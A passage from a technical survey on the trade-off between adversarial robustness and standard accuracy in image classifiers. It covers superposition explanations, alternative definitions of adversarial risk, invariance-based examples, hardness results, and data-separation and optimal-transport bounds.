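Two papers from 2025 attribute the weakness to how a network stores its features. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store more features if the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly changes the reading of every feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference stays small in natural inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can choose combinations of features that natural inputs never produce.

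A small example shows how this creates errors. Suppose a network has to report which of four numbers is the largest but can store only two values. It treats the four numbers as steps right, up, left and down, and stores the point where the steps end. For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0), that point is 0.6 to the right and 0.5 up, and the network correctly reports the first number. An attacker raises the third number from 0 to 0.15. The point is then 0.45 to the right and still 0.5 up, so the network reports the second number. The first number is still the largest, so the answer is wrong even under the true-label notion.

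Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks on a larger version of this task. For a linear network, the best way to turn class j into class k is to change each input in proportion to

v · (w_k − w_j)

where v is the direction in which the network stores that input and w_j and w_k are the directions from which it reads the two classes. Perturbations from PGD closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions gave zero. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored every class at right angles to the others, and 1,000 attacks failed to produce a single error.

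The account also predicts that attacks transfer between networks that arrange the classes in the same way. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations forced the networks into the same arrangement, 98% transferred. The examples that transfer behave as Ilyas and colleagues described, and the rest resemble Nakkiran's bugs.

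Results for image classifiers are less conclusive. Stevinson and colleagues compressed the last layer of a vision transformer for CIFAR-10 to two dimensions. The overlaps between classes in that layer then predicted how an attack affected classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, one for each class, the correlation was 0.16. The two-dimensional network had a standard accuracy of 58.7%, against 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. Overlap in the last layer thus explains attacks on heavily compressed networks but explains little about attacks on more accurate ones, although earlier layers may contain interference that this test did not measure.

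Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack in both directions. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activations down into separate features. The autoencoders worked better on robust versions of the network, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. A PGD attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

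Both papers dispute part of the earlier explanation. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the fragile patterns belong to the data, and that a network is vulnerable because it has learned them. Stevinson and colleagues reply that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how the network represents it. The two views conflict less than the titles suggest, because Ilyas and colleagues' 2019 paper defines a feature as a function of all inputs, including perturbed ones. Two networks may compute the same thing on every natural image and still respond differently to an attack. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the wrongly labelled pictures taught networks something real because the perturbations contained interfering combinations of useful features.

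They also argue that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable. Superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one, so a network that gives it up to become robust loses capacity. But this would be a different trade-off from the one in the 2018 theorem. That theorem applies to every classifier, whatever its size, whereas a larger network could in principle make up for a shortage of dimensions. It is also uncertain whether superposition is the main cause. Gorton and Lewis cannot say how much it contributes in real networks, and Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is enough to cause adversarial examples, and that others may arise without it.

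## 2018 to 2022: the objection that the conflict comes from the definition

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues relies on the stability notion, which requires a classifier to give every point in the perturbation ball the label of the original input. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argued that this choice creates the conflict between robustness and accuracy. They would not call a perturbation adversarial if it changes the correct answer, because a classifier is then right to change its prediction. They proved that under a definition that excludes such perturbations, the most accurate classifier is also perfectly robust.

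### Leaving out perturbations that change the answer

The new definition needs a way to decide whether a perturbation has changed the answer. For this, Suggala and colleagues use a base classifier g, which in vision tasks could be a person. A perturbation that moves x to another point z in the ball is adversarial for a classifier h if

h(x) = g(x), g(z) = g(x) and h(z) ≠ g(x)

The first condition leaves out inputs that h already gets wrong, since those are ordinary errors. The second leaves out perturbations that change the base classifier's answer. The new adversarial risk is the share of inputs that have at least one such perturbation, and the designer minimises

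standard error + λ · (new adversarial risk)

where λ sets how much robustness matters.

Their main theorem states that if the base classifier g is Bayes-optimal, every classifier that minimises this sum is also Bayes-optimal, whatever the value of λ. Since g never disagrees with itself, its adversarial risk is zero, and no classifier has a lower standard error. Any classifier that disagrees with g on more than a negligible share of the data has a higher standard error and therefore a higher sum. The theorem also holds for the logistic loss, a smooth substitute for counting errors that is common in training, if the more likely label for every input has a probability at least slightly above one half. Both results assume that the classifier can be any function, which is not true of any real network.

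In the same paper, Suggala and colleagues gave a margin condition under which minimising the stability risk does not reduce accuracy. The condition is that some Bayes-optimal classifier never changes its prediction inside the ball around any data point. If no Bayes-optimal classifier meets it, a large enough λ always leads to a less accurate classifier. They illustrated this with two squares in the plane, each at a distance of 1 from the line between them. In one square 70% of the labels are positive, and in the other 30%, so the lowest possible standard error is 30%. Linear classifiers trained with the stability notion kept this error rate for perturbation sizes up to 1. At larger sizes the error could rise, though it did not when λ was small.

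### Why accurate classifiers can still be fragile

Suggala and colleagues showed that ordinary training isn't sufficient even if robustness and accuracy no longer conflict, because a classifier can be almost as accurate as the best one and still have a high adversarial risk under their definition. Small weights on many irrelevant features barely affect accuracy, but an attacker can change all of those features at once.

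Even a perfectly trained classifier can be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Suppose the data vary in only k of d coordinates and the others are always zero. The weights on the unused coordinates do not affect the training loss, so gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. An attacker can then change the prediction on at least 95% of inputs by altering those coordinates, and the perturbation needed in each one shrinks as the number of unused coordinates grows. The base classifier ignores the unused coordinates, so all these perturbations count as adversarial. Adversarial training is still useful here because it selects a robust classifier from many equally accurate ones.

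The new risk is much harder to minimise in practice than the old one, because the trainer has to know g at every perturbed input that the attack tries. When g is a person, this is infeasible, since a single pass over CIFAR-10 with the seven-step attack of Mądry and colleagues produces 350,000 perturbed images. Suggala and colleagues left the algorithm to future work, but suggested either querying the base classifier as a black box or replacing it with a large network already trained on related data. With the second approach, if the attack also fools the substitute network, training will treat the change in the substitute's label as a change in the true class and ignore exactly the perturbations it is meant to resist.

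### The labels in the example with 900 weak features

The new definition makes a large difference in the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. Take the earlier example, with 900 weak features of mean 0.1y and a strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time. The evidence for the label +1 is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of +1 divided by the probability of −1. In this model

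log-odds = 0.2 · (sum of the weak features) ± 2.94

where the sign of the last term is the sign of the strong feature.

For an input labelled +1, the sum of the weak features has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 30, so the log-odds average about 21, with a standard deviation of about 6. The attack subtracts 0.2 from each weak feature, which lowers their sum by 180 and the log-odds by 36, to an average of about −15. At that average, the label −1 is about three million times as likely as +1. The attack changes the Bayes-optimal label for over 99% of inputs.

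An attacked +1 input also looks exactly like a natural −1 input with the same strong feature, as in the proof of the 2018 theorem, so anyone who saw it without knowing about the attack should label it −1.

The table compares the three classifiers from the earlier example at a perturbation size of 0.2. The last two columns use the Bayes-optimal classifier as the ground truth, and the attacker changes only the weak features.

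| Classifier | Standard error | Stability risk | True-label risk | Suggala and colleagues' risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.05% | 99.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Strong feature alone | 5% | 5% | 99.4% | 0 |
| Average of the weak features | 0.13% | 99.87% | 99.9% | 95% |

The strong-feature classifier is more robust than the Bayes-optimal classifier under the stability notion, but less robust under the true-label notion. It keeps its original answer after the attack has made that answer wrong, so it has an error within reach of nearly every input. Neither classifier is penalised under the definition of Suggala and colleagues, because the strong-feature classifier's prediction never changes and the Bayes-optimal prediction changes only when it should. The two then differ only in standard accuracy, which is higher for the Bayes-optimal classifier.

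The averaging classifier shows how strict the new definition can be. It disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier only when the average is close to zero, which is rare in the data. But an attacker can move the average of almost any input into that narrow range. For the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is right, this changes the averaging classifier's answer but not the Bayes-optimal one.

### Whose judgement is the ground truth?

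Whether the flipped labels matter depends on what a label describes. Suppose that y records whether a patient has a disease, the strong feature is a reliable test and the weak features are 900 routine measurements. An attacker who alters the measurements in the patient's file does not change whether the patient has the disease, so the original label is still correct, and a doctor who expects tampering should rely on the test. The stability notion suits this case, and the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues proved is real. If the label instead describes the input itself, such as what a picture shows, the original label need not be correct for the perturbed input.

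For pictures, defenders of the trade-off can reply that the ground truth is human judgement, which a change of a few grey levels does not affect. In the model, this means treating the strong feature as what a person sees and using it as the base classifier g. The trade-off then returns even under the new definition. The Bayes-optimal classifier has an adversarial risk of 94%, while the strong feature alone has an adversarial risk of zero but a standard error of 5%. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. When g is not Bayes-optimal, minimising standard error favours the Bayes-optimal classifier and minimising adversarial risk favours g, so the compromise depends on λ.

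Anyone who gives this reply has to explain why a machine could predict the labels better than human judgement would. People supplied the labels in many data sets, so Suggala and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat a person as the Bayes-optimal classifier. If that is exactly right, and small perturbations never change a person's answer, then human judgement is both perfectly robust and as accurate as possible, and robustness and accuracy do not conflict in principle under any of the definitions.

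The trade-off remains only if the labels contain information that is in the picture but that people do not use. For example, a breeder might label a photograph of a dog from its pedigree, and faint patterns in the fur might reveal the breed to a network but not to a person. Random labelling mistakes would not be enough, because no classifier could predict them. A classifier that ignores the extra information to become robust loses accuracy, but no more than the difference in accuracy between human judgement and the best possible classifier.

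Changing the definition therefore removes the conflict in the 2018 theorem only where the perturbation changes the correct label. If people still see the same object after a perturbation of 8/255, the correct label stays the same, and both definitions penalise a network that changes its prediction. In that case the definition cannot explain why Tsipras and colleagues' network lost 13 percentage points of standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that perturbation size.

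### Robust networks that miss real changes

The stability notion can also mislead in the opposite direction, by rewarding a network for ignoring changes that should alter its prediction. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) searched for "invariance-based" adversarial examples, in which a small perturbation changes the true class but not the network's prediction. The same five researchers extended this work in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020).

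Their attack on MNIST does not use the network. It starts from a test digit and compares it with training digits of other classes, after rotating, shifting, shearing and resizing them in ways that should not change their class. It picks the closest match and makes the test digit more like it. One version limits the ℓ0 distance, which is the number of pixels changed. It finds the pixels that differ substantially, groups them into clusters and tries adding different combinations of clusters to the original. It then uses a generative model to pick the combination that looks most like a real digit of the new class. Successful examples changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The ℓ∞ version blends the two images until each pixel has reached its limit.

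Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits. Tramèr and colleagues also included digits that one of them had edited by hand within the same limits.

| Perturbation | Share of images whose label people changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automatic | 55% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.4, by hand | 88% |

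(The stated rule is that at least 70% of the labellers must agree on a new label. By that rule the 2019 text counts only 48 successes for ℓ0 and 14 for ℓ∞ at 0.3, so the higher figures in its table probably count every image for which the most common answer was a new one.)

Mądry and colleagues used an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 for MNIST, so the standard benchmark already includes perturbations that turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues took the automatically generated examples that had changed people's answers and measured how often each network agreed with the new label.

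| Network | ℓ0 examples | ℓ∞ limit 0.3 | ℓ∞ limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Designed for ℓ0 robustness | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

ABS compares a digit with a learned model of each class, and Binary-ABS does the same after rounding every pixel to black or white. The rounding explains much of Binary-ABS's apparent robustness, since it removes most small changes before they reach the classifier. It also removes a faint grey stroke, even when the stroke turns a one into a four.

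Every robust network agreed with people less often than the ordinary one did, but this comparison depends on the choice of ordinary network. The one that Jacobsen and colleagues had tested a year earlier agreed with people on only 54% of the ℓ0 examples, a lower rate than two of the robust networks, and on none of the ℓ∞ examples. In a further, more convincing experiment, Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with ℓ∞ limits from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the limit grew, and even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one.

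Their clearest case is a network whose designers had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, no ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.4 could change its correct prediction. On all 100 automatic examples of that size, including those that had not changed people's answers, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits it agreed with people 12% of the time. A network that always gave the original label would agree with people just as often, because people had changed their answers on 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the hand-edited ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, and an unchanged prediction is often wrong at this perturbation size.

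A smaller limit would not fully solve the problem, because ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances do not match what people see. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise at the same distance was imperceptible. A limit above 19 would require the network to call the pineapple a goldfinch, while a limit below 19 may leave it sensitive to larger changes that do not matter. A distance that always ranked images of the same class as closer than images of other classes would avoid this dilemma. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could then label any image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

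They also proposed that a network can ignore real changes of class and still do well on the test set because data sets contain "overly robust" features, which predict the label but do not define it. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an eight and hardly changes under small perturbations, but nobody would define an eight that way. These features are the opposite of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation limits still did worse than an ordinary network.

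### Perturbation sizes that adapt to the data

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, proposed varying the perturbation limit from input to input, since one limit may not suit them all. Their simplest example of a fixed limit that is too large has two equally common data points with different labels, closer together than the limit. The Bayes-optimal classifier labels both correctly but has a stability risk of 1, because each point can be perturbed into the other. A constant classifier mislabels half of the data but has a stability risk of 1/2, the lowest possible.

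To find a safe perturbation size, they defined the margin rate, the share of the data within a distance r of the Bayes-optimal classifier's decision boundary. If the margin rate at r is 1%, a classifier with the lowest possible stability risk at that size loses at most 1 percentage point of standard accuracy. This relaxes the margin condition of Suggala and colleagues, which requires a rate of zero. In the example with 900 weak features, the rate is over 99% at a perturbation size of 0.2 but only about 3% at 0.05, so the large conflict appears only when the attacker is strong enough to change most of the correct answers. The transition can be abrupt, as Chowdhury and Urner showed by constructing data for which the most robust and the most accurate classifiers disagree on half of all inputs at a size slightly above the safe one.

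The adaptive robust loss assigns each input the largest ball around it in which the Bayes-optimal classifier does not change its prediction. A classifier makes an error if it mislabels the input or changes its prediction inside that ball. Under this definition, the Bayes-optimal classifier's only errors are the inputs it mislabels, so the trade-off disappears.

Nobody knows the Bayes-optimal classifier for a real task, so for training they estimate the radius from the data. They measure the distance from each training example to the nearest one with a different label and take at most half of it, so that balls with different labels never overlap. If one pair of examples with different labels is 0.2 apart and another is 1.1 apart, a fixed perturbation size must be at most 0.1 to avoid a conflict, whereas the adaptive one can be up to 0.1 for the first pair and 0.55 for the second. They then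 add random points from each ball to the training set, giving each point the label of the example at the ball's centre.

Chowdhury and Urner proved that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on such data still approaches perfect standard accuracy when each input has only one possible label. But the number of examples their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and their experiments used only artificial data. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) similarly aims for the most robust classifier among those that match the accuracy of the Bayes-optimal one. Both proposals put accuracy first and maximize robustness within that limit. Someone who takes human judgement as the ground truth, and thinks the labels depart from it, would put robustness first.

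### The price of the true-label notion

These proposals all need some knowledge of the correct labels away from the data. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), who prefer the true-label notion, showed how serious this need is for it in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. They proved that if an attacker can flip a single bit of the input, only trivial classes of functions can be learned robustly under every data distribution from a reasonable number of random examples. A trivial class contains at most two functions, and if it contains two, they differ on every input, so one example is enough to tell them apart.

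A two-bit example illustrates the main idea. Suppose the correct label is either the first bit of the input or the second, and the two bits are equal in all the data. Both functions then have a standard error of zero, whichever is correct. But when an attacker flips the first bit, the two functions give different answers, and any classifier must disagree with one of them. Its true-label risks under the two possible ground truths therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Even unlimited data would not help, because it would include no inputs whose bits differ.

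Gourdeau and colleagues extend this to any non-trivial class by taking two functions that agree on some inputs and disagree on others. If an input where they agree is changed one bit at a time into an input where they disagree, some single flip must take it from agreement to disagreement. Let z be the input just before that flip. They then choose a data distribution in which the bits that matter nearly always have the same values as in z. A sample of reasonable size may well contain no example that separates the two functions, yet most test inputs are one flip away from an input where the functions disagree.

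The stability notion avoids this difficulty because every point in the ball takes the label of the original input. Suppose the data contain a third copy of the same bit. A majority vote of the three copies withstands any single flip, so its stability risk is zero, and a learner can find it without knowing which copy determines the label. The problem is as hard as before under the true-label notion, because flipping the first copy still changes the correct label under one ground truth and not the other. Gourdeau contrasts her result with a 2019 theorem by Montasser and colleagues, who proved that learning is possible for every data distribution under the stability notion, provided that some classifier in the class has no robust errors. Their method extends each example's label to its entire ball, which is not valid under the true-label notion.

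One could object that the two-variable example is unfair because, if two features are always equal in reality, an input in which they differ may not mean anything. Gourdeau herself raises this point about duplicated features. Tramèr and colleagues allow for such cases with a "garbage class" of inputs that have no correct label. But someone must decide which inputs belong to it, and that again requires knowledge the data do not contain.

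Restrictions on the data help only against weak attackers. Gourdeau and colleagues showed that if neighbouring bit strings have similar probabilities, a learner can robustly learn ANDs of input bits when the number of bits an attacker can flip grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Against stronger attackers, the learner needs prohibitively many examples, even when all strings are equally likely. For ρ flips, the number grows almost as fast as 4^ρ, which is about a million for ten flips. This is because an AND of 2ρ bits is "yes" on only one string in 4^ρ, so a smaller random sample will probably contain only "no" answers and won't show which bits matter. But an attacker with ρ flips can turn at least half of all strings into a "yes".

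The other remedy is to let the learner ask questions. In her thesis, Gourdeau shows that asking for the correct labels of individual points near the training examples does not remove this exponential growth. A stronger kind of question makes robust learning possible for every data distribution, at least for some classes of functions. The learner proposes a classifier and asks whether it is correct everywhere within a given distance of a training example. If it isn't, the answer includes a point where it fails. For many classes, no method works if that distance is smaller than the perturbation size. A person can label individual perturbed images, but could not answer this stronger kind of question about every image within that distance.

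## 2019 to 2020: whether real data force a trade-off

The proofs that robustness reduces accuracy assume particular kinds of data, which may not include real images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) kept the definition of robustness as stability and measured the distances between images in four standard data sets. The distances between images of different classes were much larger than the perturbations in typical attacks. They concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not from the data.

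### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from every training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The last column of the table gives half the smallest distance between training images with different labels, which is the largest perturbation size at which balls around these images do not overlap. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 0.031 is about 8/255.

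| Data set | Usual perturbation size | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Largest size without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

Two of these results depend on leaving out a few images. One SVHN picture appears twice in the training set, once labelled as a one and once as a five, and another pair includes an obvious labelling mistake. In restricted ImageNet, three pictures appear under both the cat and dog labels, and two more are very noisy.

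### A classifier built from distances

If whole classes, and not just the images in a sample, are this far apart (a distance of 2r), then a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each input to the class containing the point nearest to that input.

An unperturbed input is a member of its class, so its distance to that class is zero. Its distance to every other class is at least 2r. After a perturbation smaller than r, the input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so its original class is still the nearest. With the CIFAR-10 figures, a dog picture perturbed by 0.031 is within 0.031 of the dog class and at least 0.181 from every other class.

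Yang and colleagues divide each distance by r and use the results as the classifier's scores. No score can then change by more than 1/r times the size of the perturbation. A function with such a limit on its rate of change is Lipschitz, or locally Lipschitz if the limit holds only near certain points. A classifier can therefore be robust if its scores change slowly near the data and differ enough between classes.

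The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every image that a class could contain. When only a training set is available, the same rule becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which may be inaccurate. On the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, for example, the ideal distance classifier is robust but the nearest-neighbour classifier fails.

To check that ordinary networks can represent a robust classifier, Yang and colleagues trained three networks with access to the test images. Accuracy under attack on those images was 99.98% for MNIST, 99.90% for SVHN and 99.99% for CIFAR-10. The networks therefore have enough capacity to classify correctly throughout the balls around these images. The experiment does not show whether they can do the same for images they have not seen.

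### From a sample to all images

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured data sets, not the distributions behind them. They argue that close pairs with different labels must be rare, because none appeared in the test sets. The absence of such pairs is weaker evidence than it seems, because random points in many dimensions are nearly always far apart, even when their classes overlap.

The model of Tsipras and colleagues is a useful check on the separation test because its classes certainly overlap. With 900 weak features and 25,000 examples of each class, the closest pair with different labels would typically be about 3.2 apart in ℓ∞ distance. That is eight times the 0.4 needed to keep the balls from overlapping at a perturbation size of 0.2. The corresponding ratio for CIFAR-10 is only 3.4. A sample from this model would therefore pass the test easily, even though no classifier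 for it can be both highly accurate and robust.

A control experiment in the same paper supports this doubt. Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. The smallest distance between training images with different labels fell from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST and from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10. Both new distances are still more than twice the usual perturbation size, so a classifier could fit even random labels robustly on these training sets, though nobody could predict such labels for new images. The average distance on CIFAR-10 fell only from 0.479 to 0.476. The measurement mostly shows that the images are far from one another, whatever their class.

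Measuring the separation also misses most labelling mistakes. A picture of a dog labelled as a cat reduces the measured separation only if it is close to another picture of a dog. Exact duplicates with different labels are easier to find, but they do not create a trade-off by themselves, since every classifier must get one of the two wrong even without an attack.

Separation also does not guarantee that the original label is correct throughout the ball. MNIST is separated at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, since twice that limit, 0.6, is less than the smallest distance between images with different labels, 0.737. Yet Tramèr and colleagues changed what people saw in some digits without exceeding that limit.

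### Smoothness and generalisation in trained networks

Yang and colleagues considered two reasons why training might not find a robust and accurate classifier even if one exists. The networks' outputs might change too quickly near the data, or robust networks might generalise poorly to new images. To measure how quickly the outputs change, they searched the ball around each test image for the largest change in output relative to the size of the perturbation, then averaged the results over the test images.

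The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at a perturbation size of 0.031. Gradient regularisation penalises a network whose loss changes quickly with the input. Their version of robust self-training adds the loss on perturbed images to the loss on the originals. TRADES instead adds a penalty for predictions that differ between an original image and its perturbed version.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Under attack, test images | Under attack, training images | Rate of change |
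|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 93.5% | 26 |
| Robust self-training | 83.9% | 41.8% | 85.3% | 24 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 48.6% | 91.2% | 13 |

The robust networks are much smoother than the ordinary one, but smoothness is not enough to make a network robust. Gradient regularisation produced a network almost as smooth as the adversarially trained one, but with half its accuracy under attack. The larger problem is generalisation, because the adversarially trained network classified almost all its training images correctly under attack but misclassified more than half of the test images under attack.

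Yang and colleagues therefore added dropout, a common technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network relies less on any particular unit. Each cell below gives standard accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

| Data and training | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary | 95.9% / 2.7% | 96.7% / 1.5% |
| SVHN, robust self-training | 92.4% / 51.4% | 95.2% / 55.2% |
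| SVHN, TRADES | 91.8% / 58.1% | 93.5% / 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.5% / 43.5% | 85.2% / 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.5% / 48.6% | 84.7% / 52.3% |

On SVHN, dropout improved both standard and robust accuracy and brought robust self-training within 1.5 percentage points of the best ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 the gains were small, and the TRADES network was still 9 points less accurate than an ordinary one. Dropout also reduced the gap between accuracy on training and test images under attack, but mainly by lowering accuracy on the training images. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, the gap shrank by 16 points, while accuracy on the test images under attack rose by fewer than 4. These figures come from single training runs, and a stronger attack lowered most of the robust accuracies by a few points.

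The distance between classes does not predict how much standard accuracy robust networks lose either. Of the four data sets, SVHN has the smallest distance relative to the perturbation size, but its robust networks lost less accuracy than those for CIFAR-10.

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, obtained a guarantee from smoothness by adding random noise to each input before classifying it. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε can raise the expected error by at most

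2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

where Φ(t) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below t standard deviations above its mean. With ε and σ both at 0.5, the limit is 38 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 they report a standard accuracy above 82% and a guaranteed robust accuracy of 45% at that perturbation size. They take the bound as evidence that accuracy and robustness do not conflict. But it only compares a classifier's robust error with its own standard error, and adding more noise can narrow that difference while making every image harder to label.

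### Errors that no classifier can avoid

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, had already found a way to calculate the lowest robust error that any classifier could achieve on a given set of images. Suppose that a three and a seven are no more than twice the perturbation size apart. Their perturbation balls then overlap, so every classifier makes a robust error on at least one of them. Now form as many such pairs as possible, using each image only once. Each pair adds at least one error, so with n images of each class and m pairs

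lowest possible robust error = m / 2n

With 100 images of each class and ten pairs, for example, the minimum is 5%. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier always reaches this minimum. They also used optimal transport to extend the result from finite sets to probability distributions. Optimal transport finds the way to move one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty for a move is 0 if the two balls overlap and 1 if they do not. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses the same mathematics to derive further bounds from the geometry of each class.

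Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, using 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the minimum error for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was zero until the limit reached 0.5, at which point an attacker can turn any image uniform grey. For CIFAR-10, it was zero up to 0.2, more than six times the usual limit.

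With ℓ2 perturbations, they compared the minimum error with the error of adversarially trained networks and found a gap that widened as the perturbations grew. Training stopped working beyond a perturbation size of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet the perturbations needed to reduce every classifier to random guessing were much larger on CIFAR-10 than on the other two. Overlap between classes therefore does not easily explain why robust training was hardest on CIFAR-10, where the classes were the most widely separated.

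Yang and colleagues cite these results to support their own, but both studies rely on distances between sampled images, so both may miss overlap in the full distribution. A minimum error of zero on 4,000 images does not prove that the minimum for all images is zero.

### Trade-offs when classes overlap

The same method gives an exact answer for two equally common classes that follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. The trade-off depends on whether the attacker's perturbation ball has the same shape as the spread of the data. Suppose every feature varies independently with variance 1, so each class forms a round cloud. An ℓ2 ball is also round, and the best attack moves every input straight towards the mean of the other class. This brings the two clouds closer together without changing the best boundary, so the same classifier is the most accurate at every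 perturbation size.

An ℓ∞ ball is a cube, so an attacker can change every feature by the same amount, however informative the feature is. For example, suppose one feature has a mean of 2 in the first class and −2 in the second, and 100 weaker features have means of 0.2 and −0.2. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.2 can move the means of all the weak features to 0, but it can only move the strong feature's means to 1.8 and −1.8.

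| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ size 0.2 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights proportional to the means | 99.8% | 89.8% | 96.6% |
| Strong feature only | 97.7% | 96.4% | 84.1% |

The first classifier has the highest possible standard accuracy and the highest possible robust accuracy against the ℓ2 attack. The second classifier is optimal against the ℓ∞ attack, so maximizing robust accuracy against that attack means giving up about 2 percentage points of standard accuracy.

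Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, showed that a trade-off can also occur with ℓ2 attacks if one class is more common than the other. Consider a single feature with a variance of 1 and a mean of 2 in a class that makes up 10% of the data, and a mean of −2 in the other 90%. The most accurate classifier places its boundary at

ln(9) / (2 × 2) ≈ 0.55

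which is closer to the rare class because a doubtful input probably belongs to the common one. An attacker with a perturbation size of 1 can in effect move the two means to 1 and −1. The feature then provides weaker evidence, so the classifier should rely more on how common each class is, and the best boundary moves to ln(9) / (2 × 1), or about 1.10.

| Boundary | Standard error | Standard error on the rare class | Robust error |
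|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.2% | 7.3% | 8.7% |
| 1.10 | 1.9% | 18.4% | 7.0% |

Dobriban and colleagues proved that no other classifier avoids this conflict, whatever the training method or amount of data. When the two classes are equally common, the boundary stays at zero and the conflict disappears. A third class can have a more drastic effect. In their example, three overlapping classes lie in a row, with 35%, 30% and 35% of the data, and the most robust classifier never predicts the middle class. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) analyses a more general two-class model that allows any covariance and any class proportions.

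*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) concerns problems where the answer is a number instead of a class. Suppose that the answer is w·x plus random noise, and a linear predictor uses weights v. An ℓ2 attack of size ε can shift the prediction by ε‖v‖, so the worst-case error is

|answer − v·x| + ε‖v‖

The true weights w give the smallest ordinary error. Shrinking them by a small fraction barely increases that error but reduces ε‖v‖ by the same fraction, so the most robust predictor always has smaller weights. If the features are independent with a variance of 1, w has a norm of 1, and ε and the standard deviation of the noise are both 0.5, shrinking the weights to about 73% of their true values minimizes the average squared error under attack. That error falls from 0.90 to 0.79, while the ordinary error rises from 0.25 to 0.32. This calculation treats the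 original answer as still correct after the attack, as the stability notion does for labels.

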